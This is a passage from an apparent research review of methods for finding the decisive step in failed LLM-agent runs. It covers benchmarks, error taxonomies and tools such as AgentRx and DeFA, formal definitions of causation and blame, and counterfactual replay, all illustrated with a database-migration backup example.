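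Some of the remaining error probably comes from the labels. Analysts who disagree about how a run should have gone will choose different steps, but the test accepts only one. *Who&When Pro*, a newer dataset of 12,326 failed runs, avoids this problem by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and injecting an error there, so the step where the failure began is known. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2, given the whole trajectory, identified the decisive step in 18% of the Who&When runs and 70% of a sample of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. Labels may not explain the whole gap, because the newer runs are also shorter and an injected error may stand out in an otherwise sound run. The choice of dataset changes the score far more than any method described below does.

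The usual starting point for error categories is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which sorts failures into 14 modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Huo and colleagues report that its main lesson, drawn from more than 1,600 traces, is that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. MAST is useful for learning what tends to go wrong across many runs, but it does not identify a decisive step. It also has no label for an outage or a website that refuses access, as Barke and colleagues point out, so an analyst who uses it has to describe every failure as a fault of the agents or their design.

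### How AgentRx reaches a diagnosis

AgentRx, a program that Barke and colleagues built, gives the judge a list of the constraints that a run violated. Constraints are conditions that a sound run should meet. AgentRx first converts the log into a common format and then writes two kinds of constraints. Global constraints come from the tools' schemas, which specify the inputs each tool accepts, and from the job's written policy, if there is one. For dynamic constraints, a language model writes new ones at each step, based on the task and the run so far.

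Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion that must then hold. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint requiring the reported number to match the tool's reply, recounted the options and found a mismatch. Ordinary code checks constraints like this one, and a language model checks those that depend on what a text means. AgentRx logs every violation, along with the step where it happened and the evidence.

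The judge then receives the task, the trajectory, the log of violations and a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each error category. It picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and it can disregard a logged violation if the context suggests it was harmless. A diagnosis costs about $0.18 with the cheaper version of the method, which generates all its constraints at once, compared with $0.05 for a judge alone.

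Writing constraints step by step helps with ex ante judgement, because the constraints for a given step depend only on what had happened by then, so the outcome cannot influence them. However, the judge reads the whole trajectory and knows that the run failed.

To test the program, Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs by hand, which took 62.5 hours. They marked everything that went wrong in a run and then chose the decisive failure. Three annotators labelled 30 of the runs independently, with an average agreement of 0.89 on Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

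kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 20% by chance, for example, kappa is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. A score of 0.89 shows that trained people apply these labels consistently, but they could do so even if the labels left open who was at fault.

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Decisive step found by judge alone | With AgentRx |
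|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 30% | 43% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80% | 83% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Mixed set from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 10 | 52% | 62% |

The last column slightly overstates AgentRx's performance, because it gives the best of several configurations for each set of runs. For the cloud incidents, the best configuration used the checklist without the log of violations. Deng and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, found that AgentRx scored 36–40% on Who&When, about twice the score of a judge that simply read the whole run. On Who&When Pro, AgentRx scored 64–69%, slightly below the simple judge on average. The log of violations therefore seems to help with some kinds of failure and not with others.

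### Nine categories of error

The annotators developed their categories from the runs and added more until further runs produced no new kinds of failure. The table shows the percentage of decisive failures in each one.

| Category | What happened | Retail | Cloud | Web and files | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | The agent ignored directions or the agreed plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
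| Invention of information | It made up, changed or left out facts | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Invalid invocation | It sent a tool a malformed request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Misinterpretation of output | It misread what a tool or agent returned | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Under-specified intent | It lacked information that the task required | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
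| Intent not supported | No tool could do what the user asked | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked it | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System failure | It could not reach a tool or service | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The mix of failures depends heavily on the setting. Cloud incidents produced six of the eight system failures, and web tasks produced nine of the ten blocked runs. Misread output is common in every setting, which fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that agents often have the evidence but do not use it.

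### Labels that sound external

Three of the categories seem to excuse the agent: system failure, guardrails triggered and under-specified intent. Together they cover 39 of the 170 runs, or 23%. A company would be wrong to treat all of these failures as bad luck.

To label a step a system failure, the judge must determine whether the agent called a tool that should have been available, whether an explicit connection error such as a timeout came back, and whether the cause was something other than a malformed request. These questions don't cover what the agent did before or after the error, so the label identifies where the fault surfaced but not whether the agent should have retried, checked or prepared.

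The definition of the decisive step has a similar gap. Barke and colleagues describe it both as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the first from which the agent "does not recover". These descriptions agree in most runs but can differ in an outage. If the only suitable service is down all day, no agent could recover. If it is down for thirty seconds and the agent gives up after one attempt, the agent could have recovered but didn't. Both failures get the same label, and the logs may show the same timeout.

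"Guardrails triggered" covers very different kinds of block: refusals under a safety policy, CAPTCHAs, login pages, paywalls and sites that forbid automated visitors. A paywall is always there, so a careful agent would look for another source, but a content filter that stops a harmless message is much harder to anticipate. The judge must consider whether the plan would have worked without the block, but an agent with a workable plan can still be careless to rely on a site known to block bots.

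It also matters whether the run was already bound to fail when the block came. The web and file runs are a random sample of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. Those Magentic-One runs are probably the 58 in which Wang and colleagues found 26 crashes caused by a content filter. If so, about 20 of the 44 sampled runs should contain such a crash, yet the annotators gave only nine the guardrails label. They may have found an earlier fatal error in the other crashed runs, or they may have overlooked some of the crashes, as the original annotators seem to have done.

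"Under-specified intent" is the most misleading of the three labels because it seems to blame the user, while the last item on its checklist is whether the agent went ahead without missing information or failed to ask for it. In the retail tests, where this is the largest category, a simulated customer could answer questions, so an agent that guessed instead of asking misjudged, provided the customer knew the answer. An agent working alone on a cloud incident at night may have nobody to ask, and the same label could then be a fair excuse.

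This category is hard for software to recognise. In Barke and colleagues' breakdown of the retail results, the judge never applied the label correctly, with or without the log of violations. The log did raise accuracy on system failures from 0% to 67%, but only one of the 39 retail runs was a system failure, so the improvement amounts to two correct answers in three attempts at the same run.

Judges sometimes confuse agent errors with outside failures, in both directions. In one cloud run, a database query failed because its endpoint was down, but the log was full of checks on whether the agent had chosen the right query and cluster, which pointed the judge towards an agent error. The method is prone to this mistake because its constraints mostly describe what an agent ought to do. In a web run, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it. The judge instead chose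 a safety block at step 51, long after the real mistake, and so attributed the agent's failure to an outside restriction.

*Verifying the Verifiers* describes a more consistent bias. The paper introduces AutoTriage, a judge for failures on a software engineering benchmark, where a run can fail because the agent erred or because the task itself is defective. The weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and gave plausible defences of the agent. The best configuration, in which GPT-5.2 Codex could run code and tests in a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93 between human annotators. This result is encouraging for separating agent errors from environment faults, but a defective test is easier to check than the foreseeability of an outage because the judge can run the test.

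In labelling their own dataset, Yeh and colleagues separate an event from the agent's response to it. This is a finer distinction than most researchers draw, and a single label per run cannot capture it. They began with 100 failed runs and removed 12 that they did not blame on the agent, either because a search service timed out whatever the query or because the log was empty. In the other 88, they count an agent's poor response to a tool error as the agent's mistake. They treat a first unsuccessful search as ordinary exploration, but if the agent repeats the same query after getting the same result, they count every repeat as an error.

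Removing the 12 runs, however, leaves the dataset without blameless failures, so it cannot show whether a program would recognise one. Who&When names a step at fault in every run, and Who&When Pro inserts one. The AgentRx judge can answer "inconclusive", but the correct answer is always a particular step. Programs that do well on these tests can find the step most likely to be at fault in runs assumed to have one, but their scores are little evidence of how often they would blame an agent for bad luck.

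### The migration case under AgentRx

The log of the migration case ends with a failed connection in both versions. If AgentRx analyzed this log, the label it assigned would probably depend on what the log and the policy contain.

| Situation | Likely label in A (2% risk) | Likely label in B (0.1% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about backups, status page unread | System failure | System failure |
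| Policy requires a backup | Instruction adherence | Instruction adherence |
| No rule, agent read the status page first | Misinterpretation of output | System failure |

Only the last row separates the misjudgment in A from the reasonable choice in B. In the first row, the maintenance notice never appears in the trajectory, so AgentRx has nothing to base a constraint on. An agent that never looks at the status page therefore shows fewer violations than one that reads the notice and ignores it, although both were careless. In the second row, the program correctly reports that the agent broke a rule, but the rule is worth following only in A.

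Adding questions to the checklist would help, and Barke and colleagues designed it so that others can extend it. An investigator could add whether a warning was easy to find, what a precaution would have required, and what the agent did after the first error. The program could answer the last question from the trajectory. For the other two, it would need the status page as it stood that day and an estimate of the risk, neither of which is in the log.

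### Following an error through a run

An early mistake and its visible result may be dozens of steps apart. DeFA, a method by Deng and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the path between them. It first builds an event dependency graph, in which each step is a point and a link shows that a later step used something from an earlier one. Some links follow from the system's conventions, such as the link between a request and a tool's reply. A language model infers the others from the content, for example when a calculation uses a number that an agent found earlier. If the run is long, DeFA divides it into segments and analyses each one in full alongside summaries of the rest.

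The model then lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements, and traces where each error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it. The result is a second graph, of how the failure spread. Finally, a judge considers each plausible culprit and asks whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether it would have turned failure into success. (Here the judge only imagines the alternative; a later section covers methods that test it.)

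In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five. The correct answer was six. Judging by the final answer alone, the mistake could as easily have been in the retrieval as in the comparison. But the table retrieved at step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and the agent at step 16 left it out and used the eleventh film instead. DeFA therefore identified step 16 as the source of the error, in agreement with the human label.

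With GLM-5.2 as the model, DeFA found the decisive step in 53% of the Who&When runs, compared with 44% for the best of seven other methods, and in 80% of the sample from Who&When Pro, compared with 72%. Much of the gain seems to come from the links between candidate steps, because accuracy on Who&When fell from 53% to 40% when Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same steps without the links. In long runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA was right only 17% of the time. It also chose the correct error category in at most 41% of the newer Who&When Pro runs, so a company that sorts failures by category would act on wrong labels more often than right ones.

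DeFA would probably handle the migration case better than AgentRx, because its judge looks for what the agent could have done differently. But a backup would have saved the data in both versions, so a judge that counts every skipped backup as an error will mark the reasonable choice in B as wrong along with the careless one in A.

### Unusual steps and mistaken ones

Labelled failures are expensive, so some researchers train their programs without them. Yeh and colleagues' method, OAT, learns only from successful runs. It uses a language model's internal activations to turn each step into a vector, and learns how these vectors normally change over a run. For a failed run, it predicts the vector for each step. The step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual one.

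About 100 successful runs were enough to train OAT, and it takes milliseconds once the activations are available. It is better at producing a shortlist of steps than at identifying the decisive one. On Who&When, the three steps it ranked as most unusual included the decisive one in 45% of runs. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues allowed it only one guess and used a smaller model to produce the vectors, it found 17% of the decisive steps in short runs and 10% in long ones.

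Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an anomaly is not necessarily a cause. In one version of their method, OAT flags any step whose score exceeds the 80th percentile of scores in successful runs that it did not train on, so it would flag about a fifth of the steps in successful runs. In failed runs of the kind it had trained on, annotators had marked on average only 44% of the flagged steps as errors.

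A step can be unusual for many reasons other than a mistake. The task may be rare, or the agent may have found a better method than earlier agents did. The environment may also have changed, in which case the agent should act differently. For example, an agent may stop a migration after an error message, check what survived and ask its owner for instructions. A program that has only smooth migrations for comparison will flag those steps as unusual.

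An error can also be hard to find because its consequences often look worse than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and then failed in its attempts to recover. Those failed attempts are easier to notice than the wrong click, which looks much like a right one.

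Their method, SOAP, passes some of the suspicion back. It learns from failed runs whose decisive steps are unknown, and gives each step a score according to how little it has in common with certain patterns in those runs. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much the model draws on each earlier part of a text, to estimate which steps depend on which. The final score of a step is

final score = own score + γ × weighted average of the scores of later steps

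where the weights reflect how strongly each later step depends on this one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With a model of 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the decisive step in 48% of short Who&When runs and 34% of long ones. Passing suspicion back accounted for about eight points of the first figure but only one of the second. The method is also not entirely free of labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose γ and the relevant patterns.

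Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, use anomalies more cautiously. Their program DuoTrace shortlists the most unusual fifth of the steps, plus the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. A language model then judges which step was decisive. The shortlist contained the decisive step in 91% of long Who&When runs and 98% of short ones, and using it improved the accuracy of all six language models tested as judges. On a harder collection of real-world runs, their accuracy rose from 4–9% to 15–23%, so they were still usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that harmless deviations may score as highly unusual and that an error resembling normal behaviour may be left off the shortlist.

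The mistake in version A of the migration case is of this kind. Because 98% of such migrations succeed without a backup, a program that learns from successful runs would treat skipping the backup as normal and taking one as unusual. When an outage came, the program would flag the connection error or the agent's confused response to it, and miss the decision to skip the backup.

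## Testing causation and blame with counterfactuals

A skipped backup looks ordinary until someone compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had made one. Computer scientists have turned such comparisons, which philosophers call counterfactuals, into exact tests of causation and measures of blame. Researchers have recently begun to run counterfactuals on real agents by restoring a failed run to an earlier point and letting the agent continue from a different action.

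### Causal models and the but-for test

A structural causal model represents a situation as a set of variables linked by equations. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, and an equation determines each of the others. The migration case needs only three variables, each equal to 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

loss = outage × (1 − backup)

To find out what would have happened under a different choice, an analyst changes the variable for that choice, keeps the outside factors the same and solves the equations again. Causal modellers call this an intervention. In both versions of the case there was an outage and no backup, so the loss is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Setting the backup to 1 gives a loss of 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

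The skipped backup and the outage are therefore both but-for causes of the loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened if either had been absent. Courts also start with this test. It gives the same answers in A and B because the equation contains no probabilities.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the provider stores backups on the same volume as the live data, and the outage wipes the volume. The skipped backup now fails the test, because the outage would have destroyed a backup too. The storage arrangement also fails, because the agent made no backup that separate storage could have saved. Only the outage passes, although the owner would have kept the data if the agent had made a backup and the provider had stored it on another volume.

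The test also fails when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files at noon, and a faulty clean-up script would have deleted them at one o'clock. The files would have been gone by evening even without the agent's mistake, so by the but-for test the agent did not cause the loss. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

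Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to handle such cases. The version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) has three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, if some suitable set of other variables had kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

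In the second example, the script deleted nothing, because the files were already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the agent's deletion, the files survive, so the agent's deletion was an actual cause. The script was not a cause, because the files would have been lost without it. In the first example, the skipped backup and the bad storage are a cause only together, so each is part of a cause.

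These answers depend on what the model includes. If a log records that two deletion commands ran but not which ran first, an analyst can only treat them as joint causes. Critics also object to how such definitions are made. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, complain that researchers developed most of them by fitting them to a few textbook examples, and that problems with pre-emption remain after several revisions. Halpern admits in the 2015 paper that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful. The dispute matters little for the migration case, where every definition discussed here counts the skipped backup as a cause, but it matters more when several agents act in turn.

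### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They use an earlier version of the definition, which allows the analyst to change other variables as well as hold them fixed. An action that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise,

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes was critical, so k is 0 and each of these voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

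In both versions of the migration case, skipping the backup has a responsibility of 1. If the provider stores backups on the volume that is lost, this falls to 1/2, because one other thing would have to change before skipping the backup made a difference. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. In the original case, the outage and the skipped backup each have a responsibility of 1.

Blame also depends on what the agent could expect. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's epistemic state as the situations it considers possible before acting, with a probability for each. The degree of blame is the average responsibility the action would have across those situations, weighted by probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have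 a degree of blame of 1/10.

The agent in the migration case faces two possible situations. If an outage occurs, skipping the backup has a responsibility of 1 for the loss, and if no outage occurs, there is no loss.

Blame in A = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

Blame in B = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

The degree of blame now differs between the versions, but it doesn't by itself show whether the agent made a mistake. Skipping the backup in A was a mistake even though the blame is only 0.02. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the alternatives open to the agent, and with them the cost of the precaution. In this simple case, an analyst can account for that cost by comparing the degree of blame with the cost of the backup divided by the loss it prevents, which is 1/100, or 0.01. Blame is above this threshold in A and below it in B. A cheaper backup would lower the threshold without changing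 the blame.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include the cost in the measure itself. They begin with how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, then reduce the result if the alternative was more costly:

blameworthiness = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

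If there are several alternatives, the analyst uses the highest figure. The analyst chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action, to reflect how far cost should excuse the agent. In the paper's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made Tom's death certain, but if N is small, the cost of saving Tom reduces Bob's blame almost to nothing.

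With N = 10, skipping the backup scores 0.02 × 9/10 = 0.018 in A and 0.001 × 9/10 = 0.0009 in B. Changing N scales both scores equally, so B's score is always one-twentieth of A's and never zero. In the formula, cost only reduces blame, but in B the cost of the backup made skipping it the right choice. A company that uses this measure will therefore assign a little blame for every unlucky run, and will still have to compare cost and risk separately to decide which runs to correct.

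### The agent that never read the status page

All these figures depend on whose probabilities are used. Suppose the agent in version A never opened the provider's status page and put the risk of an outage at 0.1%, although the page showed a risk of 2%. Its blame is 0.001 if we use its own estimate, the same as for the blameless agent in version B, but 0.02 if we use the estimate it would have made after reading the page.

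Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be judged against either what the agent believed or what it would have believed after investigating. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. They leave lawyers to argue over which standard applies, and note that different legal theories have used both, as well as what the person believed after the event.

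Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue more firmly that a drunk driver's confidence in his driving should not reduce his blame for running someone over, and that a doctor too lazy to read the warnings should be judged on the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, takes the other side, at least in his formal definition. He informally describes the requirement as whether the agent should have been able to foresee the result, but the definition uses the agent's subjective probabilities. An agent is responsible if its action caused the outcome and, by its own estimate, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. An agent can also be responsible under a second condition, which applies when no alternative would have made the outcome less likely. His degree of responsibility is the sum of the increase in the probability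 of the outcome and α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where the analyst chooses the weight α.

| Measure of skipping the backup | A, page read | A, page unread | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Their blame, on the probabilities the agent held | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Their blame, on those it ought to have held | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
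| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, N = 10, on those it ought to have held | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| Beckers, α = 0.5, on those it held | 0.03 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

Using the agent's own probabilities to assign blame has the unwelcome result that an agent gets less blame if it does less to look for risks. An agent that never considers outages gives them a probability of zero and escapes responsibility completely. These probabilities are also hard to use in practice, because a language model usually acts without stating one, and any it gives afterwards is as unreliable as its other explanations of its own behaviour.

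The probabilities the agent ought to have held are therefore the better standard for finding misjudgments. But "ought" needs a limit, since an agent could learn almost anything with enough effort. One way to set the limit is to treat looking for information as a choice with its own benefits and drawbacks. Suppose maintenance notices appear on one day in twenty. Before opening the page, a well-informed agent should put the risk of an outage at 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. This is well under the 1% at which a backup becomes worthwhile, so the agent would be right to skip the backup if it had no way to find out more.

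But the agent could have read the page. If it finds a notice there, it can spend 1 on a backup and avoid an expected loss of 2, for a net gain of 1. Notices appear on one day in twenty, so reading the page is worth 0.05 per migration on average. The agent is to blame for not knowing about a notice if reading the page costs less than that, which it surely does when the page is public and one tool call away. If the deployer has blocked web access, the agent should be judged by the probability it could reach without the page.

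This calculation also places the mistake at an earlier step. An agent that read the notice and still skipped the backup misjudged a known risk, while one that never opened the page failed to look. The second agent's degree of blame for not looking is the chance of a notice followed by an outage, 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. That equals the blame for skipping the backup in B, but only the failure to look was a mistake, again because looking was less of a burden than making the backup.

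### When the loss would have happened anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also disagree with Beckers about an agent that could not have made the outcome less likely. Beckers imagines two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will fire. Neither shot raised the probability of death, so neither assassin is responsible under a definition based only on such increases. Beckers finds this unacceptable and adds the second route, under which an agent is also responsible if an alternative would have left the outcome just as likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. Each assassin could have held fire, so both are responsible.

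Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise the problem. In their version, a group of fishermen wipes out a fish stock, and each is justifiably confident that the others will overfish whatever he does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1 because together the fishermen could have left enough fish. They leave open how to divide the blame among the group's members.

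Beckers's rule gives a stranger result when the loss does not depend on anyone's bad behaviour. Suppose the agent in version A knows that the provider stores backups on the doomed volume. The chance of a loss is then 2% whatever the agent does, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is zero. By Beckers's definition the agent is responsible, because the missing backup counts as one of the causes and the agent could have avoided being a cause by taking a backup. Yet that backup would have cost 1 without reducing the chance of a loss. Beckers could reply that he is defining responsibility, which comes before blame, and that blame would also have to take costs into account. For a postmortem that has to decide whether to change the agent, zero is more useful. Beckers's rule is more useful when two agents each delete a file, assuming the other will delete it anyway.

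### Running the counterfactual on a real agent

The equation for the migration case can be solved by hand, but nobody can write one for what a language model would have done next. The judge in DeFA, the method that traces how an error spreads through a run, has to predict this without rerunning the agent. The alternative is to restore the environment to the moment before a step, replace the agent's action, keep outside events as they were and let the agent continue. Because the agent's outputs are partly random, this experiment needs repeated runs and a control that keeps the original action.

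Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. They took 62 runs in which an agent had failed and usually failed again when it retried the task. They showed each run to 13 frontier models and asked each model to choose one step and one replacement action. Before every intervention, their software replays the recorded actions and checks that each observation comes back identical. The same agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The score is

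causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. If they had not subtracted this control rate, a worthless diagnosis would have looked right more than a quarter of the time. Grok 4.7 had the highest repair, at 51.3 percentage points, but its lead over the other 12 models was not statistically significant.

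In one failed run, the results depended on which step a model changed and how. The agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an email that left out something the task required. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and with seven of the replacements the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in the control. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, although it succeeded in three of the five controls. Two models changed step 34 to make the agent look up an order, which raised its success from none to three out of five.

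Replay can therefore find several places where a different action would have saved the same run. It shows that an action made a difference, but not that the action was a mistake. Canale and Soulis say that the step where a repair works need not be the earliest cause. A model's success at repair is also only loosely related to its agreement with other models about the decisive step. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on repair but first on how often it chose the step most other models chose.

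The results include some of the best evidence on agents that fail to look at available information. Many replacement actions made the agent read a document, page or order it had skipped. These raised the success rate by 41 points on average, compared with 47 for replacements that redid the faulty action. In 33 of the runs, part of the necessary information was in images, and in 17 of these the agent never opened one. Replacement actions raised the success rate by 50 points in those 17 runs, compared with 28 in the other 16. In many of these failures, the agent could evidently use the information once it had it.

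An investigator could run the same test on the agent that never read the status page, replacing one action so that the agent opens the page. If it then takes a backup, its mistake was failing to check the page. If it reads the notice and still skips the backup, it also weighs risks badly, and teaching it to check the page would not be enough.

### Keeping outside events fixed

Canale and Soulis used a deterministic environment and excluded runs that ended in infrastructure errors, so none of their failures involves an outage. When outside events are random, an investigator also has to decide whether to repeat the same events or draw new ones, and the two experiments answer different questions.

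Replaying the migration case with the outage happening every time tests causation. In both A and B, the agent loses 100 each time it skips the backup and 1 each time it takes one. Drawing the outage at random in each replay estimates how good the choice was beforehand, because the agent that skips the backup then loses 100 only as often as outages occur. Measuring the risk in B with any precision takes thousands of these random replays, and someone still has to set the simulator's outage rate.

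The second experiment is easy to run by accident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of an environment whose tools fail at random. A fixed script, with no language model, continued from 24 states. The restored copies matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tool failure rate was 5% and in 20 states when it was 20%. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator that decided when tools failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

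A replay of the migration case with this fault might restore the database perfectly but leave out the outage, which would make the skipped backup look harmless. Comparing copies with one another would not reveal the problem. Checking the final results would not have revealed it in this test either, because they were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose that anyone who attributes a failure to an agent's history should first report how closely an unaltered replay matches the original run. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

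### Random outputs and irreversible actions

The agent's behavior is also random. Even at their most predictable settings, models hosted on companies' shared servers can give different outputs for the same input. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, therefore treats the result of an intervention as a range of outcomes with a confidence interval. His basic experiment lets the same model choose again at one step, then continues the run many times and measures how often it still fails.

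This makes the cause hard to find, because choosing again at an early step means choosing again at every later one. An irrelevant early step can seem important only because the agent gets another chance at the step that mattered. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still has a measurable effect, which he calls the point of commitment. This can come later than the decisive step. If the agent in version A decides against a backup early on and then passes up a last chance to make one just before the migration begins, the point of commitment is that last chance.

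Testing steps one at a time also gives misleading results when two errors are harmful only together. Correcting either one saves the run, so each seems to account for the whole failure. Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, which average the difference each step makes over every combination of the others. In an artificial example with a known answer, the method gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the harmless one about zero. He has validated it only on such artificial examples.

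Many real environments cannot be reset to test a different action, such as after an agent has emailed a customer or deleted a production database. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and he leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-runs repaired attempts at programming and mathematics problems, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict the outcome. That prediction may be right, but the model makes it from a transcript, without re-running the attempt.

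*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that even where a full rerun is possible, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method instead edits what the agent sees at one decision point. A company that wants to test counterfactuals after an incident therefore needs to have already taken snapshots and kept a sandbox that behaves like the real system.

### When the causal structure is unknown

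Suppose server X fails while running an agent's job, and an investigator asks whether server Y would have done better. Each server's records show that it fails on 2% of jobs. If the failures are independent, Y would almost certainly have worked. If the servers share a power supply and fail only when it does, Y would have failed too. Separate records for each server fit both models, and running more replays in a simulator won't help if its designer chose the wrong model.

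In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) acknowledge the general form of this problem, which is that several causal models can produce the same probabilities but different answers about what would have happened. They choose Gumbel-Max models, a class that rules out one kind of implausible answer. This is a reasonable convention, but an analyst can't use it to find out whether two servers share a power supply.

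Missing facts about the initial state cause a similar problem. Khan and Soutchanski give the example of a driverless car that drives to a junction, turns, gets hacked, drives on and turns again. In their model, turning damages a car whose collision-avoidance system is corrupt. The log of actions is the same whether the system was sound at the start, in which case the hack and the second turn caused the damage, or already corrupt, in which case the first turn did. An investigator who cannot tell which case holds can assign a probability to each model and average over them, as Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame allows.

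### Several agents in sequence

Holding everything else fixed is also wrong when the other party reacts. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

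An investigator replaying an attack on an AI agent could make the same mistake. An outage is exogenous, so the investigator can replay it unchanged. But if an attacker adapts to the agent's defences, the investigator has to let the attacker adapt again in the replay, along with any other agents in the system.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of cause that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They start with a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have altered the outcome. An action in that set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the alternative history. Otherwise, they treat the action as a circumstance.

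They compared the definitions on simulated rounds of the card game Goofspiel. In most games of a version with 12 actions, the Halpern-Pearl definition included at least two actions that failed this test, and the but-for test included at least three. Correcting for these actions and for cases like the bodyguard's changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by 50–112% in total, depending on the formula. These figures show that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but they don't show which definition suits a real incident, because the rules of a card game are fully known.

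They also found a perverse incentive in Chockler and Halpern's formula. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a drink and takes the first. If he would not have used the second, his responsibility is 1. If he would have used it, his responsibility falls to 1/2, because the investigator has to change two actions to save the victim. Likewise, an agent that would have skipped the backup again at its next opportunity gets half the responsibility of one that would have corrected itself. Their own formula gives 1 in both cases because it does not count an agent's further mistakes in its favour.

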